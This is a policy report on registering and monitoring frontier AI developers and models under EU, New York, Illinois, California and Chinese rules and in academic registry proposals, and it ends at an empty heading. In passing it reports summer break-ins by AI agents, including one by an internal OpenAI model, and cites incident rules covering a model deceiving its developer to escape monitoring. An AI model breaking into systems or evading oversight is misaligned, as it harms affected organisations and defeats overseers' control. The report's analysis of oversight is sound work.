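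Longer reports would help, but they have limits too. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that even with documents and access to models, officials can miss the judgements behind a company's safety claims. Lena cites OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI counted the model's refusal of a dangerous task as a success, assuming it could have done the task if it had been willing.

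If a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails at 30, it scores 70% under OpenAI's rule, which counts refusals as successes. A company that counted refusals as failures would report 40% for the same behaviour. An official who saw only the two scores would think the second company had the safer model. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public classification of such scoring choices, so that each company has to say which it uses. She also notes a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would go much further than any reporting duty.

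#### Some models may fall outside the duty

The limits of the duty matter more for unreleased models. The model with the broadest confirmed role in the break-in was used only inside OpenAI, and whether the duty covers such models is in dispute. If it does not, the AI Office may have had no right to know that the model existed until it was already inside another company's systems.

Mythos 5 could raise a similar question, because Anthropic released it only to approved partners. A company that gave a model to no one in the EU could argue that it had not placed the model on the European market. The grace period also protects some well-known products. In all these cases, the provider may have obeyed the law without notifying the AI Office. The remedy would be to change or clarify the law, as stricter enforcement would achieve little.

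#### Some providers may not notify

The Commission does not seem to have publicly accused any provider of failing to notify. That is weak evidence of good compliance, because only the AI Office knows which notices it has received. Outsiders can roughly count the models that required a notice, but they cannot compare that count with the number of notices received.

The summaries of training data that providers must publish offer a rough substitute. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group in Dublin, counts 39 summaries in August 2026 and puts the number missing at about 20, roughly a third of those expected. It excludes models whose providers have until 2027 to publish a summary. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider for which it found one, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi, Huawei and Moonshot had all recently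 released models.

Chinese companies may also be ignoring the notification duty, but the summaries are weak evidence of this because the duty to publish one applies to general-purpose models far below 10^25 FLOP. A hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its provider would have to publish a summary but not notify the Commission. According to reports that AIAL cites, some Chinese models match much larger American ones in ability, but this doesn't show how much compute was used to train them.

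Some of the summaries that AIAL did not find may also exist. It found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral only by accident, on separate pages. It is also sometimes unclear which models a summary covers. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be lawful if Luna was Sol's base model and the two did not differ much.

There is still some reason to suspect that companies without a published summary have not notified the AI Office either. A company willing to omit a summary, which anyone can notice, has even less incentive to send a private notice that only the AI Office would know is missing. However, the AI Office can check some Chinese models more easily than most American ones, because their developers release the weights and state how many tokens they trained on. An official can then estimate the compute in a minute with the standard formula.

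The Commission acted on the missing summaries in August. According to Euractiv, the companies it questioned about copyright had either not published the form or not answered informal inquiries. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can repeat it and then impose a fine. It could pursue missing notices in the same way. If there were a public list under Article 52(6), researchers could compare the entries with their own estimates and point out omissions.

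### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

After the summer incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin. It asked for more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Officials still had to ask this in October, although the events had been public since the summer, which suggests that the companies' first reports lacked detail.

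On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission had not opened them as of 6 December. A spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

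Under the 2026 procedural rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission may investigate a provider and request measures before it opens proceedings. Opening proceedings would be a step towards a possible fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond.

The case would probably concern how the companies assessed risk, and nobody has reported that either of them missed a notification. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. If the exemption protects internal testing, companies will also have a stronger argument for not notifying the Commission of models they don't release. The AI Office may then continue to learn of such models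 only when a company volunteers the information or something goes wrong.

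## New York's register of large frontier developers

From 1 January 2027, the largest AI developers will have to be on a state register to operate in New York. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law forbids a "large frontier developer" from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The section is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

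### What a company has to file

Under the text in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must contain

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its principal place of business and of each office in New York
- its main owners
- the names and contact details of a first, second and third contact for officials' questions.

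Which owners a company must list depends on whether its shares trade publicly. A private company lists everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. A private developer with investors holding 30%, 12% and 4% would name the first two, but after going public it would name neither. The difference matters less than it seems because federal securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a listed company to identify themselves.

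A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or the information in the statement changes materially.

The state office that administers the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It is uncertain how much else the office will publish. Legislators may have expected the list to show owners as well as company names, since a list of names alone would not need to exclude contact details. The Act also exempts incident reports and certain risk assessments from New York's freedom of information law, but that exemption does not mention disclosure statements. The identities of large investors in private AI companies may therefore become public.

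Registered companies pay for the regulator in "pro rata shares", which the Act does not define. If the regulator cost $5 million a year and ten companies split that equally, each would pay $500,000, or $1 million if only five registered. A company that stays off the register therefore increases what its competitors pay, which gives them a reason to report it.

### What the register leaves out

Section 1428 does not require a company to list its models, training runs, compute or clusters. The only fact about compute that an entry implies is that the company has trained, or started to train, at least one model above 10^26 operations.

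Knowing that a company has registered could be useful, because outsiders often cannot tell whether it has trained a model above the compute threshold. Epoch AI's range for the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for example, includes values above and below the threshold. If Anthropic registers, it probably has at least one model above the threshold, although a cautious company might register without one. A company's absence from the register would be harder to interpret, since it might have too little revenue, no activity in New York or no model that large.

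The register also gives officials little warning of new models. If a large company starts its first 10^26 run on 1 May 2027, it must have a statement on file by that day, because the Act's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started such a run and intends to complete it. The company might then train three much larger models by the spring of 2029. Training them would not change the company's name, offices, owners or contacts, so it would not have to file again until the two-year renewal. The EU, by contrast, generally requires notice of each new model above its threshold.

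Other parts of the RAISE Act fill some of this gap. Developers must publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are probably the office's best chance of learning about an unreleased model, but only after the company has begun to use it and assessed the risk. The Act does not require either document to state the training compute.

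Developers with less revenue must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but they do not register. A well-funded start-up could therefore train a frontier model that the office learns about only when it is released.

It is also unclear who registers when one company retrains another's model. The Act's definition of a frontier model counts the compute of the original run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used". If the original run counts towards the second company's total, a large bank that adapts an open model of 2 × 10^26 operations for its call centre would have to register. If only a company's own compute counts, the bank is exempt, but so are two developers that each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model, one after the other. The second reading seems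 closer to the purpose of the law, since a bank that adapts a model for its call centre is not developing frontier AI.

The office could settle this by regulation, and it could also add questions about compute. Section 1428 requires each statement to contain "all the information required by the office", which the law firm Davis Polk (2026) takes to mean that officials can ask for more than the statute lists. With one extra question, the office could ask developers for each model above 10^26 operations and its estimated compute, so that the register would list models as well as companies. To keep that list current, the office would also have to treat a new model as a material change.

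### What it costs not to register

Section 1428 has its own penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file a statement or to correct false information. The office can impose it after giving notice and holding a hearing. Over a year it comes to

$1,000 × 365 = $365,000

which is about 0.07% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which a company has to register. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, it is less than 0.004%. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum fine under the EU AI Act is more than forty times as large as a full year of New York's daily penalty.

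The penalty could be smaller than the registration fee, for example if each company's share came to $500,000. But the office can also charge an unregistered company an amount equal to the fees it owes, so staying off the register saves no money. The company avoids only the small effort of filing and perhaps the disclosure of some owners, so even a weak penalty may be enough to get most companies to register.

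Press reports on the register usually cite much larger fines. For example, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) put "$1M fines" in its headline. That figure comes from section 1427, which lets the Attorney General sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The section covers false statements about catastrophic risk, unreported incidents, breaches of a company's own safety framework, and failure to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires.

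A disclosure statement is arguably such a document, and the law firm Wiley Rein reads the section this way in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk describes a simpler division, in which the office penalises companies that do not register and the Attorney General handles the other breaches. Wiley Rein's reading fits the text better, because section 1428 makes its daily penalty apply "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the Act.

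On that reading, a company that ignored the register throughout 2027 could owe $365,000 to the office and up to $1 million in a suit by the Attorney General. The total of $1.365 million is about 0.27% of the $500 million threshold. The total could be higher if a court treated a continuing failure as several violations, which the Act neither requires nor rules out.

The penalty clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term that the Act never defines. A company might try to exploit this drafting slip, but a court would probably take the term to mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, since the clause would otherwise have no effect.

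### The office and its portal

Hochul announced plans for the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) early in 2026. She wanted it to oversee the state's laws on AI and digital technology, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services and now administers the RAISE Act.

The office had no full-time employee until September, when Hochul announced the first (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened the registration portal on 10 November, 50 days after that announcement and 52 days before the deadline. A small staff can run a register of perhaps a dozen companies, since most of the work is checking that forms and payments have arrived, but judging quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk takes specialists.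 DIGIT will be able to get some of that expertise from a new research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and state funds. Chip Dispatch reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced her own AI enforcement unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) names Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, as its incoming head and reports that the unit was still hiring. It is still unclear how the two bodies will divide the work on unregistered companies. When reporters asked what the state would do about a company that failed to register, a spokesperson declined to give specifics.

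As of early December, no company appears to have announced that it has registered, and the state does not seem to have named any. Companies have until 1 January to register, and the duty to publish the list takes effect the same day. Chip Dispatch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the registrants.

### Registration or a light form of licensing

Section 1428 makes registration a condition of operating, but it is closer to registering a car than to getting a driving licence, because the company does not have to pass a test. A company that has filed a complete statement and paid its share may operate, whatever its safety record. The section gives DIGIT no power to refuse the statement, attach conditions or later withdraw the company's entry.

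The ban on operating without a statement carries only financial sanctions. Section 1428 does not let DIGIT halt a training run or take a model off the market. However, the Act preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General might persuade a court to order an unregistered company to stop operating. An express ban would make that case easier to argue than a mere duty to file would.

The better argument that New York has begun to license developers is that DIGIT can decide what the statement must contain. DIGIT could require each company to attach the results of a particular safety test. Because a company cannot lawfully operate without a complete statement, it would have to run the test before doing business in New York, even though no law directly ordered it to. Any such requirement would have to fit the Act's purpose of "safety and transparency", and DIGIT still could not reject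 a company for scoring badly. New York currently has a register, but DIGIT could, without new legislation, make registration considerably harder.

StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the Act that would go further. It would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and require audits by independent auditors licensed by the state. Developers themselves would not be licensed, but the proposal could also limit the computing resources they use, which would let a regulator decide what a registered company may build. Hochul has suggested that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler.

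*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the more modest approach of mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A supporter of licensing could accept that and still welcome the register, since a state would need to know who the frontier developers are before it could license them.

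### What California and Illinois collect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies the same compute and revenue tests as New York's law but created no register. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). That law requires an ownership statement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the statement among the requirements Illinois shares with California and New York, but Davis Polk states that California has no equivalent.

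| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's disclosure statement | None | Every two years and on material change | Every year and on material change |
| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
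| Summaries of risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Regularly |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

Between 2027 and 2030, a company whose details never changed would file twice in New York and four times in Illinois, which also charges fees. The Illinois agency will therefore have what it needs to keep its own register, which would also list companies.

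California has to work out which companies its law covers from the safety frameworks and transparency reports they publish and the summaries they submit. This is easy for well-known developers, but for the rest, officials have no list on which they could notice a lapsed entry. The Carnegie Endowment includes the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions California still faces in implementing SB 53. A register like New York's would help only in part, because it would also omit any company that has never filed.

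All three states learn more about safety from the other reports they require than they could from a disclosure statement. Companies must report incidents such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Illinois requires companies to send incident reports to its Attorney General as well as to the emergency agency, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Both bodies will also receive redacted copies of the audit reports, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. The audits will give Illinois an outside check on what companies tell it, which the other two laws do not provide.

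New York law lets DIGIT accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's own incident reports, but not in place of the requirements in section 1428. If such a standard were adopted, a company that followed it would still have to register in New York and pay its share of DIGIT's costs, unless Congress overrode the state law.

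## Proposals for national and international registries of AI models

New York's register will list companies. Several proposals would instead create registries of models, or have governments declare chips and training runs to one another.

### A national registry that customers help enforce

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) published *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They argued that only the companies building such models knew how they were trained and what they could do, and that governments needed this information to decide what to regulate. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was also an adviser to OpenAI at the time.

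The duty to register would begin near or slightly above the level of GPT-4. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that this threshold marked the limit of the state's knowledge rather than the point at which models became dangerous. The threshold would therefore move as the technology advanced.

Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office that would protect their trade secrets. Developers would not have to hand over the model or its data files, and the model would not have to pass any test. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive answers would face substantial penalties, including at least losing its registration.

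A developer that lost its registration would lose customers, because the law would forbid anyone to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Customers would have to ask for proof of registration, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. Suppose a developer has $500 million in annual revenue, half of it from business customers. Ignoring New York's register for a year would cost it $365,000 in daily penalties. If its business customers could not legally use its model for a year, it would lose $250 million in sales. The rule would also affect foreign developers, because it would bind their customers.

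Hadfield suggests that a customer's software might check a model's registration every time it sends the model a request. Officials could then suspend a registration as an "off-switch", for example after one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that its competitors had not yet tested for. This would work for models that customers reach through the developer's own servers, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights could keep running it after a suspension. Hadfield partly sets this problem aside because open-weight models are "considerably smaller than GPT4", but one of them, Llama 3.1-405B, has since been trained with nearly twice as much compute as GPT-4.

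### Thresholds and model families

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the idea into a detailed design, with Hadfield as one of the authors. In their example, a developer would register any model that met one of four tests:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 (100 trillion) training tokens
- at least 10^12 (1 trillion) active parameters
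- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained the model mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biological weapons or hacking, or if the model demonstrably makes dangerous work in that field easier.

The token and parameter tests would cover some models that fall below the compute threshold. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than a third of the compute threshold, but the developer would still have to register the model.

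The fourth test could cover a skilled hacking model like Anthropic's Mythos 5, even if its training compute was far below 10^26. But developers would have to register a model only before giving the public access, so one that stays with approved partners, as Mythos 5 has, might meet the test and never have to be registered. The internal OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in would not have been registered either. McKernon and colleagues accept that models can do harm before release, and think governments should eventually see them during development. They chose the later stage because early entries would be less reliable and would burden developers with paperwork for models they might never release.

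Developers also release many versions of the same model. GPT-3 began as eight models and grew to at least fifty. The design therefore groups similar models into families, and a new version needs a full entry only if it exceeds the family's previous highest level by, for example, 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability. A developer could exploit this to double training compute without a full entry by releasing five versions in a row, each trained with 15% more compute than the last (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01). Developers would also have to update their entries twice a year, which should limit such a gap to about six months.

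A register of companies avoids the question of when a new version becomes a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. New York's register takes a similar approach.

### Notice before training

Both versions of the national registry could leave a government unaware of a model until shortly before its release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes requiring developers to notify the government before they start a frontier training run. Companies would also describe their security, share safety test results, and report large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers.

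These duties closely resemble those of Executive Order 14110. Belfield mainly adds a way for each to become stricter over time. Developers would first have to expand the notice into a risk assessment arguing that the planned run is acceptably safe. Eventually, they could have to request approval, which the regulator could refuse. Reports on data centres would lead to audits and perhaps inspections.

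One proposed audit method sends a small cryptographic task to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with other work cannot answer in time. Suppose a company reports that 10,000 chips are idle but secretly uses 500 of them. If the auditor tests 50 at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the busy chips is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The test shows that a chip is busy but not what it is doing, so a company could evade it by claiming the 500 chips were serving customers. The auditor would need usage reports to check that claim.

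Belfield's main proposed penalty is to stop companies that break the rules from accumulating the newest chips. Stockpiling would protect a company only briefly because chips become outdated quickly. States would create an international agency to set common standards and monitor compliance, and would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to countries it had not certified. A registry would track each chip from factory to destruction, and Belfield thinks it could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

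The plan assumes that frontier training stays so expensive that governments need to watch only five to ten companies. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms weakened the link between compute and capability. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP is a sign that this may be happening.

### Declarations between states

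Belfield expects an international agency to consist of American allies, without China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the United States and China jointly in charge. Its draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

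For training runs below the ban's threshold, a state would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP to a joint technical body before it started. The report would give the body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse.

Each state would also submit a register of its computing clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location and network links, along with the type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. It would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, whereas the American order's threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

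The low figure is meant to make secret training impractically slow. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

to reach the banned level. But someone who secretly connected 320 H100s, at a cost of about $10 million, could get there in three months. The treaty therefore needs a way to find chips that nobody has declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies that problem for much larger operations, which use thousands of chips for months. Owners would declare their clusters and how they use them. Inspectors would check these declarations and search for hidden clusters and for undeclared work on known ones.

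The paper describes six largely independent ways of checking. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, which governments could begin with little preparation. The technical methods still need substantial research before inspectors can rely on them.

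A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting secret work on a known cluster but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a careful state will build a hidden one. The chance of detection is then about 30%, and better monitoring of known clusters would not raise it.

The table compares the four proposals that specify what a developer or state must submit.

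| | Hadfield and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Near or slightly above GPT-4 | Any of four tests, including 10^26 FLOP | Frontier run, currently about 10^26 FLOP | Run above 10^22 FLOP; cluster above 16 H100s |
| Moment of entry | Before deployment or use | Before public deployment | Before training | Before training; clusters within 120 days |
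| Contents | Size, methods, data, capabilities | The same, plus architecture, hardware, security, tests and monitoring | Planned runs, security, test results, data centres, foreign cloud jobs | Code, data, estimated compute, chip inventory |
| Access | Confidential | Confidential, but anyone can check whether a model is registered | Government and, later, allied authorities | Joint technical body, which informs the US and China |
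| Verification | Customers check registration | Customers check registration | Audits, usage reports, chip tests | Inspectors on site, intelligence |
| Penalty | At least loss of registration | Fines linked to turnover; lost customers | Halted runs, sanctions, no new chips | Halted runs, sanctions |
| Can officials refuse? | Not at entry | No | Not at first, but later yes | Yes |

### China's filing system

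Hadfield noted in 2026 that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI. New York's register will change that in January 2027. China already has a national registration system for algorithms and AI services, which applies based on their influence on the public.

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, traces China's filing duty to rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. A provider must file its algorithm and carry out a security assessment if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Since January 2023 a similar filing duty has applied to services that generate text, voices, images or virtual people, and to the companies that supply their technology.

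Generative AI services with the same kind of influence now follow one of two procedures. A provider files its service nationally, while a company whose application only calls a model that someone else has filed registers the application with a local regulator. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 national filings and 435 local registrations from April 2024 to the end of 2025, of which 446 filings and 330 registrations came in 2025.

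Another 48 services and 46 applications completed the procedures in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. A later Digital Policy Alert entry adds 72 services and 49 applications for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 services and 530 applications. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports that about 30% of the registered models are in Beijing.

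Providers must give China's algorithm registry fairly basic information, which McKernon and colleagues list as the provider's name, the field in which it uses the algorithm, and a self-assessment report, all due within ten days of publication. For generative AI, Hadfield describes a licensing system that includes a 2024 draft security standard, under which a model must answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly". A generative AI provider therefore has to show how its model behaves as well as who runs it, which is more than the word "filing" suggests.

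China's filing figures are a poor measure of the number of very large models. By the end of 2025, 748 services had been filed, more than twenty times the 33 models that Epoch AI lists above 10^25 FLOP worldwide. A small chatbot may have to be filed if it is open to the public, while an enormous model trained for a company's own research may not. Heim and Koessler note that an early draft of a Chinese AI law included training compute among several criteria for identifying "critical AI", which would have faced stricter safety and security measures.

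China's filing system shows that a government can handle a large register. Its regulators completed an average of 37 national filings a month in 2025, far more than an American or European registry for models above 10^26 FLOP would have received.

### Objections and replies

#### A registry may lead to licensing

McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, compulsory audits, pauses in development and mandatory off-switches among the measures it could make possible. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly call registration a foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need for licensing, and Belfield describes how notification requirements can lead to approval requirements.

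The best reply is that the information in a registry could also weaken the case for further regulation. If the entries showed that models were less dangerous than officials feared, companies would have better evidence that new rules were unnecessary. A legislature that wanted licences could also introduce them without first creating a registry.

That reply works less well when officials can suspend or revoke registration. The 2023 proposal explicitly allowed de-registration of developers who gave inadequate or deceptive answers. In Hadfield's later version, officials could also suspend a model because they judged its risks too high, so they would in effect decide which models may stay on the market. A law could separate registration from licensing by allowing suspension only for missing or false information, but officials would then lack the emergency power that Hadfield wants.

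#### A registry is a target for spies

A complete registry would hold valuable secrets from every leading developer in one place. McKernon and colleagues warn that a thief could learn where the hardware is, who has access to a model, how its developer trained it, and which tests revealed ways to misuse it.

A registry is less dangerous if the most valuable material stays with the developer. None of the national proposals puts model weights or training data in the registry, and even Scher and colleagues would have inspectors review code and data at the training site without taking copies. Baker and colleagues say that a list of who owns which clusters is much less sensitive than a record of what runs on them. An enemy could use such a list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

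This is a good defence of a short registry, but it is less convincing for the entry that McKernon and colleagues propose, which includes a description of the security around each model. A thief could use that description to choose the least protected developer. An official who needs to judge a company's security could read the details on the company's premises, and the registry would only have to record that the review took place.

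#### The threshold will soon be obsolete

Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms probably weaken a threshold gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust it. They also suggest adding other measures, such as capability tests or the number of users, as compute becomes a worse guide to risk.

McKernon and colleagues already combine several measures, and their fourth criterion could keep a registry useful even if the most capable models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. But it applies only if someone has shown that the model is dangerous. A developer that never tested its model for hacking would have no result that required it to register, so the rule could discourage testing. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring the tests, but the registry would then impose a safety duty as well as a duty to register.

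#### A registry cannot see those who stay away

Companies that intend no harm are the most likely to register. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly accept this but argue that when a company avoids such a light duty, it gives the authorities a reason to investigate. But the authorities first have to discover that the company has a model to register.

Customers can help draw companies into a registry when the model is for sale. Another way is to reward companies for registering. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises a proposal by Werbach for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Companies that register an agent's function, autonomy and responsible deployer would receive legal protections.

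If a company trained a model on its own chips and used it only in-house, neither customers nor rewards would reveal it. Officials would have to compare a register of chips or clusters with the training runs that companies report, or rely on an employee to tell them. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their six methods partly because they are simple and need no new technology. How well these programmes work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are to the company.

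## Voluntary reporting under the G7 Hiroshima Process

Some AI developers take part in the Hiroshima AI Process by voluntarily reporting how they manage risk. The G7, a group of large democracies, launched the process at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, collects the reports and publishes them online. The process has no compute threshold, so developers of any size can choose whether to take part.

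### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

In December 2023 G7 ministers adopted a policy framework that included a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people to recognise AI-generated content. In March 2024 the G7 committed to monitoring whether companies applied the code, and it turned to the OECD for a way to do so. The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched the final version in February 2025 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). It asked for the first reports by 15 April and has accepted others at any time since (OECD, 2025).

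An organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if it is based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or in another country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China does not appear to be in any of these groups, so Chinese developers are probably ineligible.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires participants to answer every question at least once every 12 months and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its page of participants for giving inaccurate answers or missing a year, but somebody else would first have to discover the inaccuracy.

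### What the OECD asks

The OECD's 2025 questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions, which companies answered mostly in free text. In May 2026 the OECD replaced it with the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which has 31 numbered questions, many with checkboxes. The new format is meant to be easier for small firms and to produce comparable answers. Both versions cover the same seven areas. The examples in the table come from the newer version.

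| Area | Examples of what the OECD asks |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | Where the company draws the line for unreasonable risk, whether outsiders test its models, who decides on release |
| Risk management and information security | How it isolates models during tests, protects model weights, watches for insider threats and controls AI agents |
| Transparency | What it publishes about capabilities, limitations, test results and sources of training data |
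| Governance and incidents | Which executives or board members oversee AI risk, how it records incidents |
| Content authentication | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| Research and investment | What safety research it carries out or funds |
| Human and global interests | What it does for AI education and the public benefit |

The OECD does not ask in either version how much compute a company used to train a model, what training runs it plans or what clusters it owns. The closest question is about research on environmental effects, and it gives energy use and computational efficiency as examples.

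The security questions are more pointed, and companies can tick boxes to show that they test models in isolated environments and restrict outbound internet access. The European Commission asked developers a similar question in August 2026, after that summer's break-ins by AI agents. Officials needed to know whether such restrictions worked, and a ticked box would have shown only that a company had them.

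### Who has reported

The OECD lists 25 published reports from 2025 and 35 from January to November 2026. Companies had submitted the first 19 by 23 April 2025. Sixteen of the 25 organisations listed in 2025 appear again in 2026, if an unnamed American entry is Google's, as seems likely. The other nine had gone more than 12 months without a new report.

Most of the growth came from France, which had no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, when it held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the new questionnaire. The participants vary widely and include the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, neither of which is likely to train a model near 10^25 FLOP.

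OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both 2025 and 2026, and the Canadian developer Cohere joined them in 2026. Google reported in 2025 and probably again in 2026. Amazon filed a report in October 2025 but none since. Meta and xAI have never taken part. xAI's absence matters most for tracking compute, because its Grok 4 is the largest training run Epoch AI knows of.

When the OECD (2026) launched the new version, it announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. About 20 of them had done so by the end of November, but Amazon and Mistral had not. Both may still file in time for the OECD's next full analysis. The OECD originally set the cut-off for that analysis at 1 September, but *Inside AI risk management* (OECD, 2026), written by three OECD staff, gives 15 January 2027.

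### What the answers contain

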